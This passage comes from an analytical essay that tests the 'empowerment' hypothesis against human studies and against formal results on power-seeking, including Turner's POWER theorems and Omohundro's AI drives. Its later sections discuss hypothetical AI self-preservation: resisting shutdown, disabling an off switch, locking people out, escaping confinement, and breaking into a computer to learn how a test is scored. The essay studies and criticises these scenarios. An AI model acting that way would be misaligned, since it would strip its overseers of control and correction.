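They then compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen. The main rival explanation was that players prefer elements they have rarely used. The model for this explanation gives an element the value √(log T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of moves so far and t is the number that used the element. Both explanations helped predict the choices, with a coefficient of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for rare use. The 0.38 means that each one-unit difference in empowerment score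 multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scoring pair by about 1.46.

Players also tended to choose elements they had just used, with a coefficient of 1.76. The game encourages this by leaving elements on the screen after a failed combination. Accounting for this habit hardly changed the coefficient for empowerment.

Expected success is a more serious alternative explanation. The empowerment score includes the chance that a pair will work, so a player who cared only about that chance would also seem to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues found a coefficient for empowerment of 0.08 when they compared successful pairs only with other successful pairs and failed pairs only with other failed pairs, and 0.12 when they instead added the estimated chance of success as a separate factor. These figures suggest that much of the original effect was a preference for combinations that seemed likely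 to work, although they come from different versions of the score and are not strictly comparable with 0.38. In these analyses, a one-unit increase in the empowerment score multiplies the odds by only about 1.08 to 1.13.

Players' decisions to stop are harder to explain by a preference for success. They were more likely to continue after making elements with many uses, but less likely to after successful combinations in general.

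Brändle and colleagues also ran two smaller versions of the game as experiments. In one, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures, while in the other, 98 people saw made-up names such as "Vode" and scrambled pictures. The rules for combining elements were the same in both. Empowerment predicted choices in the first version, with a coefficient of 0.30, but not in the second, where the coefficient was −0.05. This makes sense, because people can't aim for a useful element without some idea of what a combination will produce.

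However, the experimenters rewarded these participants for finding new elements, so they had a specific goal. The online players behaved similarly without a reward, perhaps because they too wanted to collect as many elements as possible. Someone with that goal would also seek elements with many uses, because these help produce new ones. The study therefore distinguishes empowerment from a preference for rarely used elements, and partly from a preference for success, but not from the wish to complete a collection. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that players might also have wanted to learn how the game works, or set themselves goals such as making a solar cell.

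### Variety or control

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared empowerment with measures of novelty and information. They recorded seven artificial agents in three Atari games, and five of them in Minecraft, and measured how much the images each agent encountered overlapped with those human players encountered. Across the 26 combinations of agent and game, this overlap correlated at 0.89 with the variety of images the agent saw, 0.79 with the information it gained about the game, and 0.66 with its empowerment. The overlap's correlation with the game's own score was 0.67, about the same as with empowerment.

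This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Matusch and colleagues measured effective empowerment over a single step, so an agent scored well for using its options rather than for having many. In Breakout, where almost every action moves the paddle, the random agent had the highest empowerment. The comparison also favours variety, because variety and the measure of human similarity both depend on which images an agent saw. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players had received.

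For *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues had 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play a simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no visible score and no instructions about what to achieve. Players who visited a greater variety of states unlocked more achievements, as did players with more empowerment. Average information gain showed no such relationship. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because a player can gain information by trying every action everywhere, even if most actions do nothing. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising throughout play.

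The link between empowerment and achievements is partly built into the measures. Lidayan and colleagues calculated a one-step channel capacity for each state from the player's own experience, treated the results of untried actions as unpredictable, and added up the capacities of all the states. The total therefore rises as a player tries more actions and learns what they reliably do. Crafter's achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can make, so players who unlock many of them will tend to have a high total, whatever their motive. Variety and empowerment also rose together across players, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

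Some of the children clearly had goals. Lidayan and colleagues examined what ten of them said to themselves during play, such as "I need meat!", and found a correlation of 0.8 between the share of remarks that expressed a goal and the average number of achievements. Ten children are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that people without instructions soon invent goals. If so, even a game without a score may not provide the goal-free condition that the hypothesis requires.

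### Machines, mobiles and children

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik connected empowerment to the way people learn about causes. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, develops the idea. Knowing that one thing causes another means knowing that changing the first would change the second. Learning about causes therefore gives a child more control over the world, and seeking control leads the child to discover causes. An agent that seeks only novelty can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because the static is always new. A drive for control would also keep a child from getting stuck there, because the child can't influence the static.

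But learning does not change an agent's channel capacity as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally defined it. A burglar who learns the password to a safe could already have typed it, so only his subjective empowerment rises. If children want subjective empowerment, the hypothesis becomes harder to separate from curiosity, because a child who wants control will do many of the same experiments as one who wants to know how things work.

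Yiu and colleagues tested the preference for control with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot, turn one star into another. The first machine produced the same size of star from every slot, the second produced a star that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. Choosing a slot gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of influence over the second machine's output and none over the output of the other two. Because the random machine also offers novelty, the design separates empowerment from novelty.

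When the experimenters added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose that slot on the second machine, compared with the one third expected by chance. This shows that children can recognize control and use it, but not that they want it for its own sake, because the experimenters had told them what to make.

The last questions are closer to a test of the hypothesis. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things at work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine. For play, 59% of adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Play is the closest this experiment comes to having no specific goal, and the children showed no preference for empowerment there. They had also used the random machine more often than adults did in the earlier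 tasks. Yiu and colleagues suggest that this may be noise in the children's answers or a particular interest in new information.

Infants provide better evidence for an early attraction to control. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to move it and varied their kicks. In similar experiments by Watson and others, babies kept turning their heads to set off a mobile or lights even when they only glanced at the result to check that it had worked. Watson's babies smiled and cooed when their movements reliably caused the effect, but not when the same effect happened whatever they did. That comparison separates control from novelty, because the babies could see the same thing in both cases.

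Separating control from information gain is harder. In a 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues, babies who could move a mobile by kicking alternated between kicking and lying still. The mobile moves less that way, but the baby finds out what kicking does, so a drive for information could produce the same behaviour. Enjoying control over one mobile is also very different from judging whole situations by how many options they offer. Ji and colleagues therefore overstate what the experiments have established when they call empowerment a motivation "thought to explain human behavior", citing several of these studies and a 2025 conference paper by Fei Dai and Gopnik.

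### One general drive or many particular ones

Even if people usually act in ways that increase their options, they may do so for different reasons. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI and neuroscience, distinguishes three. People breathe because of an innate drive. They check the weather forecast because they have learned from experience that doing so is useful. And people who have never been in prison avoid it because they have worked out, or heard from others, what it would be like. All three behaviours preserve options, but none requires a general drive to keep options open.

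Jacob Cannell, who proposes human empowerment as an objective for AI, thinks that evolution gave the human brain a powerful general learning system and relatively few innate drives, of which the most important are curiosity and a drive for options. The main exceptions, he thinks, concern sex. On his account, a baby learns to control its limbs and then discovers that its parents' beliefs strongly affect what happens to it. It tries to influence those beliefs for the same reason it tried to control its limbs, and the wish for status grows out of this. He thinks fun probably comes from curiosity and the drive for options too.

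Byrnes thinks status and play have innate drives of their own. He points out that baby mice flee from a bird-like shape overhead the first time they see one, before they could have learned that birds are dangerous. Young animals play-fight, although the benefit in real fights comes too late for them to learn from it. Rats still play after researchers have removed their cortex, the part of the brain that does much of the learning. He also believes genes strongly affect how much people care about status, largely independently of intelligence and family environment. He would not expect such differences if people wanted status only because it is useful.

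Byrnes also objects that a newborn cannot tell which actions will give it options later. Flapping is useless at first to both a baby bat and a baby human, but only the bat practises it. He accepts that innate drives taken together may approximate a drive for empowerment. A fear of heights, for example, prevents falls that would leave a person with fewer options. But it also helps people survive and have children, so he doesn't see what empowerment adds to the explanation.

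Cannell replies that an animal needs only a rough estimate based on what it already knows, and that differences in body shape explain why bats flap and babies flail. He describes a chasing game between his cat and dog, in which the cat has learned that being pinned down leaves it with few options. This explains why the cat runs once the game has started, but Byrnes asks why two animals at rest would start it.

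Cannell suggests that the desire for status could be heritable because genes alter the strength of the general drives. This is a good reply, because heritability alone can't show whether a drive is specific to status. A better test would be whether people who inherit a strong desire for status also tend to want other things that give them options, such as money and skills. If the desire for status varied independently of these other desires, Byrnes's view would be more plausible.

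Early behaviour offers a more direct test. Researchers could raise bats away from adults and have either a wing movement or a foot movement switch on a light. If the bats practised whichever movement controlled the light, and lost interest when it stopped working, that would support a general drive for control. If they flapped just as much when flapping did nothing, that would support an innate drive to flap. Byrnes expects bats raised alone to flap, but said he had not checked. Adult behaviour is harder to interpret. Someone who wants a title that brings no privileges may have an innate desire for status, or may have learned to want titles when they were useful and kept the habit.

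## How close is maximizing empowerment to seeking power?

An agent driven by empowerment avoids death, gathers resources and improves its ability to sense and act. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues recommended much the same behaviour to anyone who doesn't know what to do. Their rule of thumb was to take the actions that lead to higher status and more power, money and control. Omohundro described this behaviour as a danger in a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He warned that a robot built only to play chess would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

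Omohundro's argument starts from an agent's goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. Most goals also require matter, energy and computing power, so Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects rational systems to develop instrumental subgoals related to resources. The robot also has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps in every later game.

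Maximizing empowerment leads to the same three tendencies without chess or any other goal. Death reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, and resources usually increase it. An agent can also gain empowerment by changing its sensors and its means of acting on the world. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a creature in total darkness that can produce flashes of light. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flashes and the eyes that see them, whether or not the flashes were useful.

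The parallel is weaker when it comes to protecting goals. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being reprogrammed to play draughts, because it would then play less chess. An agent that maximizes empowerment in its original form has no such reason to resist, because a new goal doesn't change what its actions could do. But an agent like Ji and colleagues', which maximizes the total empowerment of all the states it will visit, might resist, since a new goal could take it to states with fewer options.

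### A formal measure of power

To find out how general Omohundro's argument is, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state a number. For an agent in state s with discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

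Here V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from s onwards, and the average is over some distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in s. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. A state has high POWER if an optimal agent starting there would do well on average across those reward functions.

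Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a room it can never leave. The right door leads to a hub with three exits, and the agent has to take one of them at its next step. Each exit leads to a different room it can never leave. The reward of each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

In the left room, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the room's POWER is 1/2. From the hub, the agent can go to the best of three rooms. The best of n such random rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the hub's POWER is 3/4. One-step empowerment is 0 bits in the left room and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in the hub. The hub therefore scores higher on both measures.

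However, an optimal agent does not maximize POWER. It has one particular reward function and goes where that function tells it to. If the agent is very patient, only the room where it ends up matters. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent chooses the hub for three quarters of reward functions. A less patient agent also cares about the reward in the hub itself. It chooses the hub when

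(1 − γ)R(hub) + γR(best of the three rooms) > R(left room)

This has a probability of 1/2 + γ/4, which is 62.5% when γ is 0.5 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

### What the theorem proves

The figure of three quarters depends on independent, uniform rewards, but Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result that holds for any rewards. Suppose the four rooms have rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. There are 24 ways to distribute these among the rooms, and the left room has the highest reward in only 6 of them.

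More generally, if the left room has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward of a room behind the hub makes the hub the better choice. Each arrangement that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the hub, so the left door is the better choice in at most half of the arrangements. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

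The proof requires an agent that follows an optimal policy in a world with a finite number of states and always knows which state it is in. It also requires a kind of symmetry, because the swap works only if the options in one direction include a copy of the options in the other. For agents with any degree of patience, the copy must match each entire path. For agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time, the copy only needs to match the places or cycles where they can end up. The hub example meets only this easier condition.

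In the theorem, "most" also means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. If a designer always puts a reward of 1 in the left room and none elsewhere, then that room has a POWER of 1, the hub has a POWER of 0, and an optimal agent always turns left. The theorem is still true, because most rearrangements of that reward function don't favour the left door.

Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a final state like the left room. Most reward functions make a patient agent avoid shutdown if it could instead settle in at least two other places. Their example is a moment in Pac-Man when going left means death, which leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

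For most reward functions, the agent avoids shutdown here because the other door leads to more states, not because it values survival. The same proof implies that a patient robot will tend not to stand idle forever on one particular spot. The result also depends on how the modeler describes the states. If the left door led to five distinguishable off states, each with its own reward, and the agent could choose among them, it would turn left for five eighths of reward functions.

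### Where the two measures disagree

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that POWER is better suited than empowerment to this kind of decision problem. In one of his counterexamples, an agent's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. The same happens with a ferry that sails from a port to either of two islands and must return to port on the next step. Starting from port, the captain has 1 bit of empowerment over an odd number of steps, because the ferry could end at either island, and 0 bits over an even number, because it always ends in port. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as the horizon grows. POWER uses a discount factor instead of a horizon. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the captain's POWER approaches 7/12 as the discount factor approaches 1. This is the average of 2/3, the expected reward at the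 better island, and 1/2, the expected reward at the port.

Another counterexample involves early choices that restrict later ones. A visitor has lunch in one of two cafés and then settles in one of two hotels. In a walled town, each café has a road to only one hotel, which is different for each café. In an open town, each café has a road to both hotels. In either town, the visitor can reach two places after any given number of steps, so her empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But only the open town always lets her combine the better café with the better hotel. With uniform rewards and γ at 0.5, her POWER is about 0.67 in the open town and 0.62 in the walled one. Turner accepts that measuring empowerment over whole paths might fix this, since it would give 2 bits in the open town and 1 bit in the walled one.

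POWER has the same weakness that made the burglar as empowered as the owner of the safe. Turner notes that some policy results in buying the winning lottery ticket, although it seems wrong to say that a buyer has the power to win. He therefore proposes a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one.

He illustrates this with an agent that can go to either of two forks. The plain fork leads to two final states, both easy to reach. The hidden fork leads to three, but reaching either of two of them takes one exact action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the hidden fork has a POWER of 3/4 and the plain fork 2/3. For an agent that has not found the two difficult states, the hidden fork is worth only 1/2, so the plain fork gives it more power. An agent can therefore gain power just by learning, which also matters for measuring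 people's power.

Turner also shows that optimal agents don't always seek POWER. In his example, an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while an action that leads to 2/3 is optimal for the rest. These numbers can arise in a building where the agent can either go straight to a fork with two final rooms or go first to an anteroom, where it may stay forever or continue to the same fork. The anteroom has more POWER because it adds a third place to stay, but going there only delays the agent unless the anteroom is the best of the three. An agent that maximizes two-step empowerment would always choose the anteroom and stay there, because its empowerment is 2 bits there and 1 bit at the fork.

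### Options to use and options to keep

A goal-directed agent collects options to use them. In the original hub, it gives up two rooms when it enters the third, and its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2. It accepts this loss because it now has the reward it came for.

Suppose the agent could stay in the hub indefinitely. It would have 2 bits of one-step empowerment there and none in any room, so an empowerment maximizer would go to the hub and stay. A patient goal-directed agent would stay there for only one in five reward functions, those that give the hub the highest reward.

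The value of additional options also differs. In the original hub, with more rooms behind it, the two measures are:

| Rooms behind the hub | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 |

Each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit of empowerment, whereas POWER cannot rise above 1, because no reward exceeds 1. If gathering options takes any effort, a goal-directed agent will soon find that another room isn't worth the effort. An agent that cares only about empowerment has nothing to weigh against the next bit, and can stop gaining only when its world has no more distinguishable states to reach.

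Goals can be insatiable too. A machine built to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's example of an AI that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources to prove a mathematical conjecture. But a designer can give a goal an end point or a deadline. Empowerment has no natural end point, and a designer who told an agent to stop at ten bits of empowerment would need a reason for choosing ten.

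This affects how an agent responds to shutdown. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains self-preservation by arguing that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. A chess robot might therefore let a stronger program replace it, and a robot that had finished its work would lose nothing by being switched off. But an agent that values only its own empowerment has no use for a successor, because the agent will have zero bits of empowerment after shutdown whatever the successor does.

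Even a small risk of shutdown matters to such an agent. In an open field, it can reach 221 cells in ten steps and has 7.79 bits of empowerment. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before the tenth step, whatever it does, its empowerment falls by a tenth. To get rid of the switch, it would accept confinement to an area where it could reach only 129 cells. But a shutdown beyond the agent's horizon has no effect on its empowerment, so a short horizon gives some protection.

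Goal-directed agents may take resources from people, but they eventually spend them on something. An empowerment maximizer would prefer to save them, since money offers a choice of purchases only until someone spends it. Some empowerment maximizers might want very little from the outside world. One that could type long strings on its own screen and read them back might get nearly all its empowerment that way. But it would still have a reason to guard its power supply and to acquire more memory for longer strings.

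People also interfere with an agent's control. Suppose an agent sets the switch of a lamp, and a person then reverses it 10% of the time. The agent has 0.53 bits of empowerment, the same as if a faulty switch caused the reversals, and would have 1 bit if it locked the person out. It therefore has a reason to exclude the person even if it doesn't care whether the lamp is on, whereas an agent that wants the lamp on would object only when the person turns it off. Predicting exactly when the person will intervene would also restore the full bit, so an empowerment maximizer has a reason to make people more predictable.

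Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. The lamp example shows how an agent that maximizes its own empowerment can disempower others, but not how often this happens. Engineers could avoid these problems by not building the drive into their systems, unless greater intelligence is enough to make a system pursue empowerment as an end rather than a means.

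### The theorems and trained systems

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about optimal agents, but trained systems in complex worlds are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, but they expect the main conclusions to generalize.

In his thesis, Turner extends the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that need not be optimal. The theorems mainly require that changing a procedure's settings can redirect it toward different outcomes. For example, suppose an agent chooses at random among those of the four rooms with a reward above 0.5, or among all four if none qualifies. It will still go through the hub three times in four. Turner also finds that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at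 stake.

This answers the objection about optimality, but it assumes that the agent is redirectable. An agent that turns left out of habit, whatever its reward, is not redirectable in this sense. Trained systems may have many such habits, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can be redirected toward large amounts of power. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove their own irrational habits, such as preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, which would send them round in circles. His argument applies only to systems that can examine and change themselves.

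Another objection is that designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but counting reward functions does not show this, because a designer needs only one that works. A designer who wants the agent in the left room can put the reward there. The count is more informative about unforeseen mistakes. If a designer puts the reward in a random wrong room, it is more likely to be behind the hub, because more rooms are there.

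A trained system may also pursue something other than the reward its designers used, because training a neural network on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will seek that reward in new situations. This could make power-seeking more or less likely than the theorems suggest. Turner describes a scenario in which agents learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these improved their performance in training. He considers the details implausibly specific. If something like it happened, the agents would seek power because of how training had shaped them, rather than because of the proportion of reward functions that favour power.

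Gaining unauthorized access would not by itself show that a trained system wanted access for its own sake. For example, an agent that broke into another computer to find out how a test was scored would have an instrumental reason of the kind Omohundro described.

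## Does greater intelligence make an agent want options for their own sake?

The strongest form of the universality claim is that an agent built to want something else will, once it is intelligent enough, come to value even options it knows it will never use. Such an agent wants options for their own sake and will sacrifice some of its original goal for options that cannot help achieve it, whereas an agent that treats options as a means will give things up for them only to the extent that they might help. Supporters have argued for the claim from physics, mathematics and natural selection.

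### Control first, intelligence second

Wissner-Gross, arguing from physics, told io9 that the urge for control may come before intelligence. This would reverse the familiar story, in which engineers build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world. If he is right, nobody can build an intelligent machine without this urge, because the urge is what makes it intelligent.

Wissner-Gross gave several reasons for his proposal. The physicist Raphael Bousso had found that universes that produce a lot of entropy over their lifetimes tend to have properties that suit intelligent life, and Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence itself might come from a form of entropy production over shorter periods. He also appealed to the "cognitive niche", the idea that evolution should eventually produce organisms that use internal models to predict environmental changes too fast for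 natural selection to follow. His third reason was that the best Go programs of the time sampled possible continuations and chose the move that preserved the largest fraction of wins.

The Go example counts against him. Suppose one move leaves 1,000 possible continuations, of which 500 are wins, and another leaves only 10, of which 9 are wins. The program chooses the second move, although it leaves far fewer options, because a larger share of them are wins. The cognitive niche explains why organisms benefit from predicting the future, but not what they will want to do with their predictions. Bousso's result is even less relevant, because things without intelligence, such as bonfires, also produce plenty of entropy. The 2013 simulations show at most that a drive for options can produce behaviour that looks intelligent, not that all intelligence comes from such a drive.

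Wissner-Gross also applied the idea to superintelligence. He pictured a self-rewriting AI as moving through the space of all possible programs, and suggested that maximizing causal entropy might be a fixed point, a design that further rewriting would leave in place. But Omohundro's argument about protecting goals implies that a capable program with almost any goal would keep that goal when it rewrote itself, so computing digits of pi and playing chess would be fixed points too. Wissner-Gross would need to show that programs with other goals drift toward maximizing causal entropy, and in the interview he only calls this conceivable.

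He also predicted that AIs would resist "boxing", meaning confinement by their makers. An early version of Entropica controlled an agent on a pogo stick and found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation, which he compared to an attempt to escape. He suggested redefining general intelligence as the result of a process that tries to avoid being boxed. That would make the universality claim true by definition, but it would exclude a machine that proved brilliant theorems and never tried to escape confinement.

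When io9 asked whether such a superintelligence would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. He pointed out that high-speed trading programs compete for scarce resources and have become largely detached from the slower human economy. But he thought cooperation should emerge wherever it opens more futures than competition does, as in his puzzle with the two discs.

### What the AIXI result shows

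Hayashi and Takahashi's argument is more precise, so it is easier to see where the conclusion comes from. AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions, which no real computer could do. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict its own behaviour instead. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, as a forecast of what it will do, and estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the forecast is right. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to its rule, so that it picks the action a with the highest value of

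Q(a) − λ ln [π\*(a)/ζ(a)]

where Q(a) is the expected reward, π\* is the optimal policy and λ is the weight of the new term. They intend this term to pull the forecast toward the optimal policy. In the original Self-AIXI, λ is zero and the term is absent. Their appendix makes λ positive in one passage and negative in another, which reverses the term's effect.

They connect this rule to empowerment through the variational lower bound, in which a decoder guesses an agent's actions from the results:

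variational empowerment = empowerment − D

Here D is the relative entropy between the true probabilities of the actions, given the results, and the decoder's estimates of them. Hayashi and Takahashi treat the true probabilities as the optimal policy π\* and the decoder as the forecast ζ, so D measures the gap between how the agent should behave and how it expects to behave. They argue that this gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and conclude that the agent maximizes variational empowerment. They assume that the true environment is one the agent considers possible, that computing power and memory are unlimited, and that the agent can approximate empowerment.

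Even if we grant both identifications, a D of zero only makes the estimate of empowerment accurate, without increasing the empowerment itself. Someone at a light switch whose wire has been cut has zero empowerment over the lamp, and a perfect decoder gives an estimate of zero. That is the highest the estimate can be in that situation, but reaching it gives the agent no reason to look for a lamp that works.

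The identifications are also doubtful. A decoder infers which action caused a result, while a policy chooses the next action based on the past. If the decoder equals the policy, seeing the result of a single action doesn't change the probability that the agent took it, so the mutual information is zero. Over several steps, the formula measures how strongly earlier observations affect later actions. It would therefore assign one bit of empowerment to the agent that presses whichever button matches a coin, even if the buttons did nothing and the agent's true empowerment was zero.

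Plasticity is the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports a talk in which Abel presented plasticity and empowerment as exact mirrors of each other and proved that no agent can maximize both at once. Because learning depends on plasticity, this result limits how far a drive for empowerment alone could explain intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligent agents lack the drive.

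Hayashi and Takahashi's own account of the agent's rewards suggests that empowerment is a by-product of learning. They write that Self-AIXI earns as much reward as the optimal policy in the long run, and that designers can adjust λ so that reward eventually dominates. But an agent that wanted options for their own sake would earn less than the optimal policy whenever it could trade reward for useless options, because it would make some of those trades.

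They also imagine a choice between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. They suggest that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. But AIXI considers long-term reward, so it would also prefer that region if the control might lead to more reward later, and would be indifferent only if it could not.

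### An agent that wants a dead end

Options are useful for most goals. To test whether this makes them a goal in themselves, we can consider an agent that would lose its other options by achieving its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a type of agent, taken from work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, that can achieve its goal only once and values it half as much for each step of delay. Suppose such an agent wants to be inside a vault that locks forever once someone enters.

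The vault is three steps away, and the agent gets one attempt at the door. It thinks the door has a 10% chance of being unlocked. A two-step detour to fetch a key would raise its chance of getting in to 90%. Because the reward halves in value with each step, going straight to the vault is worth 0.1 × 1/8, or about 0.013, while the detour is worth 0.9 × 1/32, or about 0.028. The agent therefore fetches the key, which gives it more options, then gives up all its options by entering the vault.

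Now suppose the agent gets a better model of the world and learns that the door is unlocked. Going straight to the door is worth 0.125, and the detour for the key at most 0.031, so it leaves the key behind. Better knowledge has reduced its desire for options, because it wanted the key only in case the door was locked. An agent that discovers a lock it hadn't known about will instead start to want the key. In both cases, the agent values the key only as a way into the vault.

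A better model doesn't give the agent a reason to change its goal either. Hibbard explains that an agent uses its current utility function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is, to judge any change to that function. If this agent started to want options for their own sake, it would stay out of the vault, and its present goal scores that outcome zero. The more accurately the agent can predict the effects of such a change, the more reliably it will reject the change.

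Hibbard therefore regards keeping options open as something an agent does to serve its utility function, and objects to calling it a drive or a goal. He illustrates this with a program he wrote in 1980 to play Othello. It scored positions using a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights from experience. It improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves available to it minus the number available to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves. But if the feature had not helped the program win, the feature's weight would have fallen to zero.

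Hibbard's conclusion is partly true by definition, because in his framework the utility function already contains everything the agent wants. He acknowledges that the framework assumes a fixed utility function and enough computing power for every calculation. Real agents may satisfy neither assumption, and the best arguments for the universality claim depend on this.

### Stand-ins that become values

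Hibbard's program needed to count available moves because it could not search every game to the end. It stored a weight for this count and used it to evaluate positions, much as if it valued having moves. An agent with limited foresight might similarly come to treat options as good in themselves.

Cannell's account of the human drive for options relies on this mechanism. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he estimates that about 100 billion "neural clock cycles" pass between a person's birth and reproduction, based on 32 years at 100 cycles per second. No brain could plan that far ahead in detail, so he thinks empowerment evolved as a stand-in.

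The evidence from human behaviour doesn't settle whether he is right about people, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would lead people to want options for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. However, it works because brains are limited. A mind that could plan all the way to a distant goal wouldn't need to pursue options as a substitute for that goal, so the argument gives no reason to expect greater intelligence to create a desire for options.

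A system that learns to value options while it is weak might still value them after it becomes much more capable. It will judge any proposed change to its values by the values it already has, including this stand-in, and may therefore keep it. The vault agent would keep its goal for the same reason. Whether a highly intelligent system wanted options for their own sake would then depend on its history, which is a weaker but more credible claim than universality.

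Cannell also argues that competition for resources would push future minds to adopt values related to empowerment. He expects people to become "posthuman", perhaps as minds that run on computers, and thinks the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change along the way. He calls empowerment "the only value that is timeless", because it is a means to every final goal.

Competition can have this effect even if no one's values change. Suppose two equally rich groups double their wealth every generation, but one of them then spends a tenth of its wealth on art each time. After 50 generations, the art lovers have about half a percent as much wealth as the other group. If wealth determines whose values shape the future, love of art will have almost no influence on it.

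But competition acts on what agents do, whatever their motives. Art lovers patient enough to invest everything for 50 generations would keep up with rivals who wanted only wealth. Cannell himself expects powerful agents with long plans to behave alike at first, whatever their final goals, and to diverge only later. While they behave alike, competition cannot favour those who want options for their own sake. It removes impatient agents and leaves a mixture of goals among the patient ones. If the competition never ends, the patient art lovers may never spend their savings, but they would still want art as much as before.

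Selection also favors leaving descendants more directly than it favors keeping options open. Cannell accepts that organisms that valued only empowerment would never mate. A Pacific salmon uses up its body in a single spawning season and dies, so it has no options left, though it may have many offspring. Similarly, a program that copied itself onto a thousand machines and then shut down could become more common than one that stayed on and kept its resources.

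### Can anyone test the claim?

Almost any behaviour maximizes options over some horizon. A gambler who takes his savings to a casino has more options that evening than a friend who stays at home, but far fewer over the following year. An observer who can choose the horizon can say that both maximized their options. The observer can also choose how to describe states. Entering the vault seems to remove all of an agent's options, but it may add options if the vault contains a dial with a thousand settings and the observer counts each setting as a different state. If supporters can choose the horizon and the states after seeing the behaviour, no observation can refute their claim.

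Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, require anyone who compares the empowerment of different systems to state in advance the horizon, the measurement precision and the boundary of each system, and to hold the precision fixed across systems. They describe the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal". Even when a comparison meets these requirements, a high score only shows what a system could do, which doesn't establish what it wants.

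Researchers could test the claim by fixing the horizon and states in advance and training a series of increasingly capable agents toward the same goal. They could then let each agent give up a little of that goal for access to rooms it will never need. If options are only a means, the amount agents give up should fall toward zero as they get better at recognizing that the rooms are useless. The universality claim predicts that the amount will stay above zero or rise for agents with many different goals. Agents would have to be certain that the rooms were useless, because one that thought it might need them later would have an instrumental reason to want access. A positive result would also have to hold across different training methods, or it might reflect a proxy for the goal that one method had instilled.

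### Physical measures that leave the goal open

Several physical theories of intelligence from 2026 make no claim that intelligence creates a goal of its own. Takahashi and Hayashi propose to measure control by empowerment per joule:

η = max over p(a) of I(A;Y)/⟨c(A)⟩

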